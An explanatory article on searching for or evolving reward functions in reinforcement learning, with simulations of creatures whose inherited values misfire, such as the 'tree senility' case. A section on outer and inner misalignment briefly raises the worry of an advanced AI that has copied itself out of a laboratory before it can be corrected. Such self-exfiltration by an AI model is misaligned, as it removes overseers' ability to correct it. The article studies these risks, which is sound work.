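# Evolving or learning reward functions, and the risk of misspecified innate values

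## Reward functions, policies and two levels of learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. People usually write it by hand, and small mistakes in it can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead used programs to search for reward functions. Such a program tries many reward functions, lets agents learn under each, and keeps those whose agents do well by a separate measure. Natural selection has done something similar with animals. A newborn mammal does not know where food is, but it already finds hunger unpleasant and milk pleasant, and these feelings guide what it learns.

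In both cases the agent learns from its reward, while the search selects agents by a different measure, such as offspring or games won. The reward and this measure can match for a very long time and then diverge, because the surroundings change or because a more capable learner finds a way to collect reward that earlier agents never found. An agent's innate values are a reward function that it has from the start of its life and that its learning does not change. They are misspecified when an agent that pursues them successfully does worse on the outcome that a designer intended or that selection favoured.

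### The parts of a learning animal

A small animal that lives in a wood and eats berries might have a reward function that gives +1 for a sweet taste, −1 for a bitter one and −0.01 for every minute of hunger. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, such as turning left at the stream and digging at the fallen oak. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) gives the usual formal definitions, in which the reward function maps each pair of a situation and an action to a number, and the policy maps each situation to a set of probabilities over actions. At the stream, for example, the animal might turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1.

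The stream itself tastes of nothing. But once the animal has found a bush beyond it, arriving at the stream is good news, and a learner needs some way to register that. The value function does this: it is the animal's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a sweet berry three steps away adds 0.81 to the value of the place where the animal stands. The animal can then steer toward places of higher value without tasting anything on the way.

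Fitness is the outcome the outer search uses to evaluate a whole life. For the animal, it is the number of surviving young; in a simulation, it might be the amount of food eaten. The animal does not learn from this total, which is complete only at the end of its life.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, relate the reward function and the value function to two older terms from psychology. The reward function corresponds to primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired, and the value function to secondary rewards, which an animal acquires by learning what predicts the primary ones. They also point out that an animal's own nervous system produces the reward when it eats a sugary berry, whereas textbooks commonly show reward arriving from the outside world. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, conclude that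 pleasant and beneficial are different properties, and that a species has to evolve the tendency to feel pleasure in the conditions that help it reproduce.

An intrinsic reward is a reward for something that serves fitness only indirectly. Suppose the animal also gets +0.1 for looking into a hollow for the first time. The hollow usually contains no food, but an animal that looks into hollows gets to know its wood, which helps it later. Intrinsic rewards are easy to confuse with secondary rewards, but Singh and colleagues treat this sort of curiosity as primary, in place from birth. They conclude that the reward for it differs from the reward for food only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. Papers on learning rewards by gradient methods use "intrinsic reward" more loosely, for any learned reward on which an agent trains.

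### The two loops

A search over reward functions runs one learning process inside another. With the berry-eater it goes like this:

1. Draw a candidate reward function, say +1 for sweet, −1 for bitter and +0.1 for a new hollow.
2. Put a newborn animal in a wood drawn from some range of woods. Its policy and value function start out blank, or nearly so.
3. Let it live. At every step it observes, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its value function and policy. The reward function stays as it was.
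4. When the life ends, record the animal's fitness and throw away everything it learned.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other newborns in other woods, and average their fitness. That average is the score of the reward function.
6. Alter the reward function in the light of the scores, for instance by keeping the best candidates and changing a few of their numbers at random, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is the inner loop, and the other steps make up the outer loop. Only the reward function passes from one life to the next, so anything the outer loop learns about woods in general has to be encoded as likes and dislikes.

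Singh and colleagues expect the reward function to capture what holds across all the woods (sweet things feed you, unexplored places are worth a look) and the value function to capture what holds only in the current one (the bush is past the stream). They call the candidate with the highest expected fitness the "optimal reward function". It is optimal for a particular learner in a particular range of environments, and a different learner may do better with different rewards.

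### Searching over rewards or over policies

An alternative is to drop the inner loop and evolve policies directly. Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe this method in the textbook section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*. It starts with a diverse set of policies, runs each one in the environment several times to score it, improves the set, and repeats. The berry-eater would then be born knowing to turn left at the stream, and would keep turning left for its whole life. A search can also evolve a policy and a reward function together. In 1992 David Ackley and Michael Littman gave simulated creatures two inherited networks, one that produced actions and one that evaluated the results.

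Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, explain the advantage of rewards by distinguishing "what" from "how". A reward function holds knowledge of what an agent should strive for, and a policy holds knowledge of how to behave. If a flood moves the stream, the animal with the evolved policy still turns left, into the water, and so will its descendants until selection changes the policy. The animal with the evolved reward finds no berries on the left, lowers its estimate of that bank, and tries somewhere else. Similarly, if the animal had longer legs, a taste for sweetness would be just as useful to it, but a sequence of steps tuned to short legs would be less so.

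Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer goals from observed behaviour, have long made a similar claim. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This assumes that the reward function does define the task. An evolved liking for sweetness correlated with reproductive success in the woods where the animal's ancestors lived, rather than defining it. The argument that reward functions transfer well therefore holds when the way to reach the goal changes but the right goal stays the same. If the new wood is full of sweet berries that cause sterility, an animal that learns how to find sweet food will reach them sooner than one that always turns left.

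Rewards are also slow because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they affect behaviour only through learning, whereas a policy acts at once. A gazelle calf has to stand soon after birth, and an animal that must be bitten by a viper before it learns to avoid vipers may die from the first bite. Zheng and colleagues think that whether knowledge is better stored in rewards or in a policy depends on the kind of knowledge a task requires.

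The strongest objection to searching for reward functions is the amount of computation it takes. A program can score a fixed policy by running it just long enough to see how well it does, but to score a reward function it has to let an agent learn from scratch, and repeat this many times because any single lifetime may go well or badly by luck. Suppose a search tries 1,000 reward functions on 100 lifetimes each, and a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps, for a total of a billion steps. If 200 steps are enough to judge a policy, testing 1,000 policies 100 times each takes 20 million steps, a fiftieth as many. The comparison is a little unfair to reward functions, since one may consist of three numbers where a policy needs thousands, and a smaller space can need fewer candidates. But a good reward function can also look poor when the learner's own settings are wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore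 test each reward function under a range of learning rates and exploration rates and keep the best result, which multiplies the computation again.

Much of the computation comes from step 4, which discards what each agent learned during its life. Bai and colleagues call such searches Darwinian and consider this loss of knowledge their main inefficiency. In the searches they call Lamarckian, offspring inherit what the parent learned. This saves a lot of relearning but makes the result harder to interpret, because a successful lineage may owe its success to an inherited policy, and its reward function might be useless to a newborn.

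Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope cite the computation required as a reason to doubt that anyone will build advanced AI systems the way evolution built brains. Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) argues that automated search suits things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and are built on fairly simple principles. Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* says that developers do not currently run billions of steps of learning from scratch for one step of an outer search. Both object to evolving whole learners. Taking a learning algorithm written by people and searching only for better values of a few numbers in its reward function is more modest, and close to the automated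 tuning of settings that Byrnes finds quite plausible, though it still requires running whole lifetimes of learning.

### Why some evaluation must be innate

Batali and Grundy argue that an animal could not learn all of its values in the way that it learns where the berries are. To learn from what it does, an animal needs some evaluation of the results, or it has no reason to change its behaviour in one direction rather than another. If it learned this evaluation too, a further evaluation must have guided that learning, and we can ask whether that one was also learned. The chain has to stop somewhere, so at least one evaluation is unlearned.

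The berry-eater innately likes sweetness. It learns to value the bush because the bush predicts sweetness, and the stream because the stream predicts the bush.

The argument requires only one crude unlearned signal, on which an animal could build an elaborate set of learned preferences. It also does not show that the unlearned evaluation is any good. Batali and Grundy rely on selection for that. An animal whose innate evaluation favours harmful actions will tend to perform them, and so is less likely to pass on the genes for that evaluation. This pressure toward accuracy is strong, but it acts only on mistakes that reduce the number of offspring in the places where the animals live. For example, a liking for sweetness would be disastrous near a certain plant that grows on another continent, but selection would not act against it until the plant arrived.

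An innate reward is also limited to responding to things that a genome can specify a detector for. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a big spider, which is bad for an animal's fitness whether it is in view or hidden nearby. A genome can specify a detector for the visual pattern of a spider, but not for "there is a spider behind that log", because that is a belief the animal formed from its own experience, in terms that no genome could specify in advance. So an animal's reward function responds to things like sweetness, pain and certain shapes, which serve as proxies for fitness because a genome cannot specify a detector for fitness itself.

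### Outer and inner misalignment

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways an agent's goals can go wrong, using terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In the paper, a training process selects systems by some objective, and the trained system searches among plans by an objective of its own. An outer alignment problem is a gap between what the programmers intended and the training objective, and an inner alignment problem is a gap between the training objective and the trained system's own objective.

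Their toy case of the inner kind is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently go to the red objects.

They also use evolution as an illustration, but caution that the analogy does not hold up well under close examination. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, but humans mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Since fitness is the objective of the search here, the gap between fitness and human goals is an inner one.

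Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" differently from their original meanings, as he warns readers. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), he starts from an agent whose reward function is a separate piece of code. In his account of the brain, the genome's innate drives correspond to this reward function. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the designer's intention and the reward function, and inner misalignment is one between the reward function and the learned value function.

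The same behaviour can be inner or outer misalignment, depending on whether the objective is taken to be fitness or reward. Suppose a new bush spreads through the berry-eater's wood, with sweet fruit that makes animals sterile. The animal eats the fruit, gets its +1, and leaves no young. If fitness is the objective, this is inner misalignment, because selection favoured offspring but produced an animal that pursues sweetness. If reward is the objective, the misalignment is outer, because the animal does what its reward function scores highly and the scores are wrong.

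In a simulation with a human designer, a gap can occur in three places, and the two usages differ on only one of them.

| Where the gap lies | Example | Fitness as the objective | Reward as the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the designer's intention and the fitness score | The designer wants healthy animals but scores the amount eaten | Outer | Outer |
| Between the fitness score and the reward function | Sweetness brings reward, and the sweet berry causes sterility | Inner | Outer |
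| Between the reward function and the learned values | All sweet berries so far were red, and the animal now seeks red | Inner | Inner |

For agents whose reward function is a separate part that a search can change, taking reward as the objective is more useful, because it separates errors in what the agent has learned from errors in the reward function, which are corrected in different ways. An animal that has learned to seek red berries, and moves to a wood where the red ones are bitter, gets a reward of −1 for its first mouthful and revises its estimate. The inner loop corrects the mistake within a day, provided that the first mouthful is not fatal. Byrnes worries about this condition in advanced AI, where a correction would come too late if an agent had already, for example, copied itself out of a laboratory. By contrast, eating the sweet, sterilising berry brings a reward of +1 every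 time, so more experience only strengthens the habit, and a faster learner acquires it sooner. Correcting it requires a change to the reward function, which in a wild population means waiting for selection.

The split is not perfectly clean, since an agent that understands its own rewards can sometimes avoid or change them. In Byrnes's example, many people refuse a drug that they know they would enjoy, because they have learned to disvalue becoming addicts. By his definitions that is inner misalignment, because the reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function scores it low and determines what they do. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and in effect rewrites part of an innate reward to agree with a learned value. The person is better off, but a designer who had relied on the original reward function to predict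 the agent's behaviour would now be wrong about it.

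## Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures with inherited goals

Natural selection gives an animal very little to learn from. An animal that makes a fatal mistake cannot correct it later, and one that survives cannot tell which of its thousands of actions kept it alive. David Ackley and Michael Littman, of the research laboratory Bellcore, asked whether creatures could still learn within their lifetimes if death was the only feedback. In their method, evolutionary reinforcement learning, selection shapes an inherited network that scores a creature's situation at every moment, and the creature learns from those scores.

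Ackley and Littman presented the work in February 1990 at a conference on artificial life, the study of simulated organisms, and published it as *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and evolution* (1999) cites it to support the idea that evolution may be able to turn sensory information into a reward signal that an animal generates for itself. The senses supply this information throughout the animal's life, but it shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing.

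### The world and its creatures

The creatures live on a 100 by 100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. The original paper left out many settings, including the learning rates. The settings below come from *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, in which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and published a full set.

Each creature stores up to 100 units of energy and has a health level between 0 and 1. A move uses 0.3 units, so a full store lasts about 333 moves. A plant gives 100 units and a dead body gives 50. An attack by a carnivore or a collision with a wall reduces health by 0.1, and the creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero. Carnivores see six cells ahead, while creatures see only four. Carnivores cannot see a creature in a tree, but the creature cannot go anywhere, including to a plant, until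 it climbs down.

The creature's brain consists of two small networks that receive the same 28 inputs. Of these, 24 describe the surroundings, with one input for each of six kinds of cell (empty, wall, plant, tree, carnivore, other creature) in each of the four compass directions. The closer the nearest cell of that kind is in that direction, the higher the input's value. The other four inputs are health, energy, whether the creature is in a tree, and a constant 1. Each network multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the results.

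- The evaluation network has one output, a score for how good the present situation is. The creature inherits its 28 weights and keeps them unchanged for life.
- The action network has two outputs, which together choose one of the four directions. The creature inherits starting values for its 56 weights, and learning then changes them.

The reward is the change in the evaluation network's output from one step to the next, so this network supplies the creature's innate values. The action network is its policy. The creature has no learned value function, so it can value only what its inherited evaluation network scores.

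According to the course notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, a creature with enough stored energy either clones itself, with some mutation, or mates with a creature nearby. In the reimplementation, reproduction happens at 60 units of energy and uses 50. The young inherit the evaluation weights and the starting weights for action, but nothing the parent learned. The outer loop therefore consists only of births and deaths, with no fitness calculation, and a reward function spreads if creatures that have it leave more descendants.

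### One learning step

As a made-up example, suppose a creature has inherited evaluation weights of +2 for a plant to the north, −1 for the constant input, and zero for everything else. It sees a plant three cells to the north. In the reimplementation, the input for a plant is 0.67 at that distance and 0.83 at two cells.

1. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.33. A logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into an evaluation of 0.58.
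2. The creature's action weights are all zero, so each direction has a 25% chance. It happens to move north.
3. The plant is now two cells away. The sum is 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.67, and the evaluation is 0.66.
4. The reward is 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08. Since this is positive, the creature changes its action weights so that moving north becomes more likely when it sees a plant there.

With the reimplementation's learning rate of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, one such change raises the chance of moving north in that situation from 25% to about 26%. The creature then repeats the change up to 20 times, stopping as soon as a new random choice of move is north again. All 20 repetitions would raise the chance to about 42%, although the creature will usually stop after three or four. If it had moved south instead, the evaluation would have fallen to 0.50, and the same procedure would have made moving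 south less likely.

Because the reward is a change in evaluation, the rewards over any period add up to the final evaluation minus the starting one. A creature that stays in a good place therefore gets no reward, but it gets a negative reward when it leaves.

The rule also complicates eating. Just before the last move, the plant is in the next cell, where its input is 1 and it adds 2 to the sum. Eating the plant removes that contribution, so with these weights the creature would learn not to take the last step. It also needs a positive weight on energy. If the energy input runs from 0 to 1 and the meal raises it from 0.4 to 1, that weight has to be above about 3.3 for the meal to produce a positive reward. Selection therefore has to get the relative sizes of the weights right as well as their signs.

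### Evolution and learning, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared how long five kinds of population lasted before dying out. The populations had both evolution and learning, learning alone, evolution alone, fixed random networks, or creatures that moved at random. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest, and those with learning alone outlasted those with evolution alone.

Counting the weights suggests an explanation for that second result, which may look odd because selection never improved the random goals of the creatures that only learned. To value a plant to the north, a creature needs one weight with the right sign, which a random weight has half the time. To approach the plant by instinct, it needs the right sign on two weights, one for each output of the action network, which happens a quarter of the time. For plants in all four directions, the chances are 1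 in 16 for the goal and 1 in 256 for the instinct. A random population therefore contains many more creatures with a useful goal than with a useful policy, and learning lets a creature work out the policy from the goal.

According to the abstract of the 1990 talk, which Yaeger (1990) quotes in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, successful individuals could live for 25,000 steps or more, and populations that became viable passed through 300 generations or more before the simulation stopped at one million steps. At that rate a generation took at most about 3,300 steps, so a successful creature could live for more than seven generations. Some runs lasted longer. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo put the longest at more than three million steps, and Littman later remembered seven million.

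### How approaching food became innate

In the long runs, the genes that made creatures value food became stable early, and the genes that made newborns approach it became stable later. A gene's stability indicates whether selection is acting on it. All genes mutate, but creatures with a damaged copy of a useful gene leave fewer young, so the working version persists, while genes that make no difference drift.

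This order is what the Baldwin effect predicts. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1896 that learning within a lifetime can guide evolution. A creature born with a liking for plants but no idea how to reach them will learn by trial and error. The liking is useful straight away, so it spreads. Once most creatures have it, a newborn that already tends to move toward plants gains an advantage by spending less time learning, so selection begins to favour that tendency too. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains that the effect depends on both the benefits and the drawbacks of learning. Learning lets creatures with incomplete instincts survive, while its drawbacks give an advantage to those born with more complete ones. No creature passes on what it learned, so the process is purely Darwinian.

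(Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes a separate experiment with about a million individuals, in which Ackley and Littman found that Lamarckian inheritance gave solutions almost twice as good as the Darwinian kind.)

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had already demonstrated the effect in a simpler simulation. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), they used a problem in which many genes have to be right together before any of them helps. They found that a single learning trial could be almost as useful to the evolutionary search as producing and testing a new organism. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) calls earlier simulations of this kind toy examples and reports the effect in creatures whose bodies evolved. Their average learning time halved within ten generations, although selection did not explicitly favour fast learning.

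Learned behaviour does not always become innate. In one task in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others. No fixed behaviour could work in both, and evolution increased the rate of learning instead of replacing learning with instinct. In Ackley and Littman's world, plants were always good to eat, so an instinct to approach them could work for every generation.

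The order in which the genes became stable is good but not conclusive evidence. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) warns that assigning some weights to evolution and others to learning does not alone demonstrate a Baldwin effect. The approach genes might also have settled later because they are harder to find, as the 1 in 256 figure above suggests. To rule this out, we would want to know when the same genes settle in populations that cannot learn, but those populations died out sooner.

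As behaviour becomes innate, selection on the reward function can weaken, an effect known as shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a well-adapted, hard-wired action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. In a population where every newborn already runs from carnivores, a mutation that makes carnivores score as good would do little harm at first, because the creatures run anyway, and it could spread by chance. Newborns would still behave well despite this dangerous innate value, but each escape would bring a negative reward, and a creature that lived long enough would gradually unlearn its instinct to run.

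### Creatures that starved in the trees

About thirty years later, Littman discussed the experiment with the writer Brian Christian, who published the conversation in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Littman said that most successful creatures had sensible goals overall, treating food as good and predators as bad, but that their goals had strange gaps when examined closely. Some creatures liked food only when it was to the north and were indifferent to it when it was to the south.

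The network's design partly explains this. A plant to the north and a plant to the south are separate inputs with separate weights, so a liking for food has to evolve separately for each of the four directions. A creature that likes food in only one direction can still survive if it wanders enough for plants to turn up on that side.

Littman also told Christian that when the researchers filled in these gaps, the creatures became so good at eating that they "ate themselves to death". It seems more likely that they ate the plants faster than the plants grew back, and then starved, than that overeating harmed them directly. In the reimplementation, surplus food does no damage because the energy store stops at 100.

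*Perpetual Novelty* (Kelly, 1990), a report from the time, gives some support to this reading. It describes how Ackley edited the genes of evolved creatures so that they used resources they had been missing. The edited creatures scored higher individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those of the unedited creatures. These populations never died out during the simulation, though Ackley suspected that they might not last beyond 300 generations. Kelly took this as proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species, but one informal trial is weak evidence for such a general claim. Kelly and Littman may also be describing different edits. If they are describing the same one, the story grew more dramatic over the years, because Kelly reported only smaller populations and Littman's later account has them dying out.

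Littman also described creatures that liked being near trees. They survived more often because they had somewhere to hide when a carnivore appeared. As they aged, they became better at doing what they liked, until they stayed in the trees all the time, ran out of food and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Large populations of tree-loving creatures still flourished.

The learning rule helps explain how a creature could get stuck in a tree. Climbing up raises the evaluation, so the creature learns to do it. Staying there leaves the evaluation unchanged, and climbing down lowers it, so the creature learns not to climb down. Each trip strengthens both tendencies, and over thousands of steps a mild preference can become a fixed habit. A positive weight on energy would counteract this, because the evaluation would fall as the creature's energy ran down, so how hard it was for a creature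 to leave must have depended on its other weights.

In Christian's account, selection never removed the habit because the creatures developed it after reaching reproductive age. The 1990 figures fit this explanation. If a generation took at most about 3,300 steps, most of selection's effect on a creature came long before step 25,000. But the creatures never get too old to reproduce if they have enough energy. One that retires to a tree gives up later offspring, so the habit must have reduced reproduction somewhat.

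A liking for trees could still spread if it helped creatures in youth more than it harmed them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of tree-lovers survive long enough to breed and have 3 young each before they stop breeding, while only 30% of the others survive but have 5 young each. Tree-lovers then average 1.8 young per creature born and the others 1.5, so the liking for trees spreads even though it eventually kills the creatures that have it.

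A better design would make trees attractive when a carnivore is near and unattractive when the creature is hungry. The evaluation network cannot represent this because it only adds up weighted inputs. A tree to the north changes the total by the same amount whether the creature is starving or being chased. Selection could adjust how much the creatures liked trees but could not make the liking depend on hunger or danger.

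Whether tree senility was a failure depends on the standard. An old creature that stayed in a tree was doing well by its own reward function, which scored that situation highly. The liking for trees also succeeded under selection, because its carriers multiplied. But the creatures that starved were worse off, and for a breeder who wanted them to live as long as possible, the reward function would be misspecified. It was not misspecified if the standard is the number of descendants, at least for creatures that learned at this speed.

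Littman similarly concluded that a reward function has to be judged together with the behaviour it produces. Creatures that learned faster would presumably have settled in the trees earlier. If they did so before breeding, selection would have acted against the liking for trees, and a reward function that suited slow learners would have been bad for them.

Ackley and Littman's published work covers the two networks, the comparison of populations and the order in which the genes became stable. The stories about the food to the north, the overeating and the starvation in the trees are anecdotes from Littman's memory, which Christian reports without counts of how many creatures were affected or at what age. They are plausible, since the design of the networks explains most of them.

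### The 2026 reimplementation

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the original paper for comparing survival without variance estimates, confidence intervals or formal tests. They also found it hard to reproduce, because it came without code or a formal description of the networks' inputs. In their own version, they ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population, ending each trial when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps. Some of their creatures were controlled by neural networks and others by short lists of soft if-then rules, which learning can adjust in the same way.

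| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, evolution and learning | 1,277 | 1,124 | 22.6% |
| Rules, learning alone | 1,149 | 980 | 13.8% |
| Networks, evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Networks, learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Rules, evolution alone | 1,013 | 891 | 6.4% |
| Networks, fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
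| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Networks, evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Among the neural networks, evolution with learning did best and learning alone beat evolution alone, as in the original. But evolution alone did 27 steps worse than moving at random, a gap that chance would not easily produce, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. It also did worse than random networks that never evolved. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain why evolution alone did so poorly.

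Creatures with rule lists outlived those with networks by about 202 steps when both had evolution and learning. Even without evolution, the creatures with rule lists did better than creatures with networks that had both. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the way a policy is represented can matter more in this world than adding evolution. However, they also gave the creatures with rule lists a rule-based evaluation, which can make the worth of a tree depend on other inputs. The original network could not do this, so some of the advantage may have come from better goals rather than better policies.

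Ackley and Littman's formal description of the problem gives each creature a constant reward for every step it stays alive and defines the best policy as the one that survives longest. In the learning algorithm, though, the creature's only reward is the change in its inherited evaluation. The experimenters compare populations by survival, but a creature pursues survival only as far as its inherited weights lead it to.

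The researchers capped trials at 2,000 steps, which they attribute to limited hardware, so the trials don't test the late failures. The successful creatures of 1990 lived for 25,000 steps or more, so a trial covers at most the first 8% of such a lifespan. A trial can still contain many generations, because the new creatures can breed as soon as they have 60 units of energy. Most of the new populations died out before the cap, which suggests that their world was harsher than the original, but this can't be checked without the missing settings.

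Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that survival statistics can handle trials that stop early. This is right for comparing survival up to step 2,000, but no statistical method can reveal a habit that would have needed another 10,000 steps to form. They suggest longer runs, which would take much more computation, to look for shielding and the Baldwin effect. The same runs could show whether old creatures still starve in the trees.

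## Simulated populations whose drives evolve

Ackley and Littman's creatures could sense their own health and energy. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful reward function could also evolve in agents that could not sense how well they were doing.

### An inaccurate motive that worked

Batali and Grundy built three abstract worlds, each with sixteen states and four actions. In one, called small-world, the states are numbered 0 to 15. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 have a fitness of +1, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 have −1, and the rest have 0. An agent in state e that takes action a moves forward 1 + ((e + a) mod 3) states, wrapping round after 15. From state 12, for example, actions 0 and 3 lead to state 13, action 1 to 14, and action 2 to 15.

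The agent sees only the number of its state, in binary. As in Ackley and Littman's design, it inherits an action network and a fixed evaluation network. If the evaluation network scores the resulting state above 0.5, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to do so. It never learns the true fitness of any state. Selection favours the agents with the highest average fitness per action in populations of 60.

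Batali and Grundy measured how accurate the evolved motives were by correlating each agent's scores for the sixteen states with the true fitness values. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The table gives averages over ten runs after 200 generations. An epoch is one visit to each state.

| World | Fitness, instinct only | Fitness, 100 epochs of learning | Fitness, 500 epochs of learning | Accuracy of motives |
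|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 | About 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | About 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. Batali and Grundy attribute this to how learning splits the problem in two. Evolution must find which states are good, and the agent must find how to reach them. In small-world, both parts are fairly simple, while working out the right action for each state directly is harder. In the other two worlds, each part is about as hard as the whole problem, and learners also lose fitness while they practise.

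Even in small-world the motives stopped well short of perfect accuracy. One agent from generation 200 scored the states like this:

| States | True fitness | Evolved score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | +1 | 0.984 to 1.000 |
| 2, 10, 14 | 0 | 0.745 to 1.000 |
| 3, 6, 7, 11, 15 | 0 | 0.000 to 0.145 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | −1 | 0.000 to 0.261 |

The agent rated three neutral states almost as highly as the good ones, and this helped it in state 12, from which it cannot reach a good state. Accurate scores would put the neutral states 14 and 15 at about 0.5, below what the learning rule's threshold requires. The agent would then learn to avoid all four actions equally, though only two are harmful. Because it overrated state 14, it learned to take action 1 and avoided the harmful actions. Batali and Grundy add that such distortions keep an agent within part of its world, so it has less to learn.

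The same distortion also led the agent to choose badly in states 7 and 11, where it could have reached a good state but usually went to the overrated states 10 and 14. Averaged over the sixteen states, its most likely actions earned 0.06 before learning and 0.63 after, compared with 0.75 for the best possible choices.

Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted reward function has advantages over an accurate one. Their agent did well with values that were wrong for half of the sixteen states, but they report no run with exactly accurate scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The distortion may also have arisen because small networks easily arrive at a simple rule. Apart from state 6, the agent liked even numbers and disliked odd ones, which separates every good state from every bad one and needs only the last binary digit. An agent with a different learning rule, which predicts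 scores and has no threshold, evolved the same pattern.

Some distortions suited only a learner that made particular mistakes. Batali and Grundy also tested agents that learn to predict the next state and then choose the action whose predicted result scores best. In mod-inc, one such agent gave high scores to only two states, one of them neutral, and its predictions were badly wrong. The errors in its scores and predictions combined to make it choose good actions most of the time. Better predictions would probably have made it perform worse, because in nine of the sixteen states it would have correctly predicted that every action led to an outcome it scored at zero.

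### Agents that learned not to mate

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, found that rewarding agents for energy can nearly wipe out a population, even though the agents die when their energy runs out. They placed 500 agents on a 200 by 200 grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice the energy that an edible one supplied. Agents could mate from the age of 1,000 days and lived for at most 7,300 days. Each parent gave a third of its current energy to the child.

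Evolution alone lost the whole population within about 1,000 days. Adding reinforcement learning, with the energy gained or lost as the reward for each action, kept the agents alive much longer but changed how they bred:

1. A young adult tries mating, partly because agents sometimes choose actions at random in order to explore.
2. Suppose it has 900 units of energy. It gives 300 to the child, so its reward for mating is −300.
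3. Moving or standing still costs far less, so the agent's learned preference for mating falls below its preference for almost anything else.
4. From then on it mates mostly by accident, when it explores. Exploration falls from half of all decisions at birth to one in twenty by day 2,000.

The parent's reward does not depend on whether the child thrives. A more far-sighted learner would also avoid reproducing, since the energy given to the child never returns to the parent. Successful foragers receive the largest penalty because they lose a third of a larger store. Agents ended up reproducing about once every 3,000 days in a population whose average age was 1,000 days, and by day 15,000 the population had almost died out.

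Selection could do little about this because the researchers had written the reward function, and it was the same for every agent. Agents did inherit preferences for particular actions, but the program set any negative learned preferences to zero and then multiplied the inherited preferences by the learned ones. If an agent had learned to dislike mating and to like some other action, even a very strong inherited urge to mate had no effect.

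Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy reward for mating with a fixed number, which they compare to an orgasm. They tried 0, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the population survived with all three. Zero was enough because every action besides mating and eating used energy. Agents improved their diet fastest with the largest reward, presumably because more births meant selection had more offspring to act on.

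Learning had another drawback that the mating reward did not remove. Many agents survived by doing nothing and saving energy, without learning which plants to eat. In a milder world, where a poisonous plant drained only as much energy as an edible one supplied, evolution alone could sustain the population, and it produced good eaters faster than evolution with learning did. Learning had kept the poor eaters alive, which the researchers call a hiding effect. They suggest putting the mating reward into the genome so that evolution could find its value.

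### Evolved rewards for food, movement and poison

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let selection set every weight in a simple reward function:

reward = w_food × items eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force used.

Each agent inherits the two weights from its single parent, with small random changes, and keeps them for life. It inherits no behaviour, so every newborn learns to move and feed from scratch. A food item gives one unit of energy, and moving uses energy. Well-fed agents are more likely to reproduce, and hungry or old ones are more likely to die. The program has no other measure of fitness.

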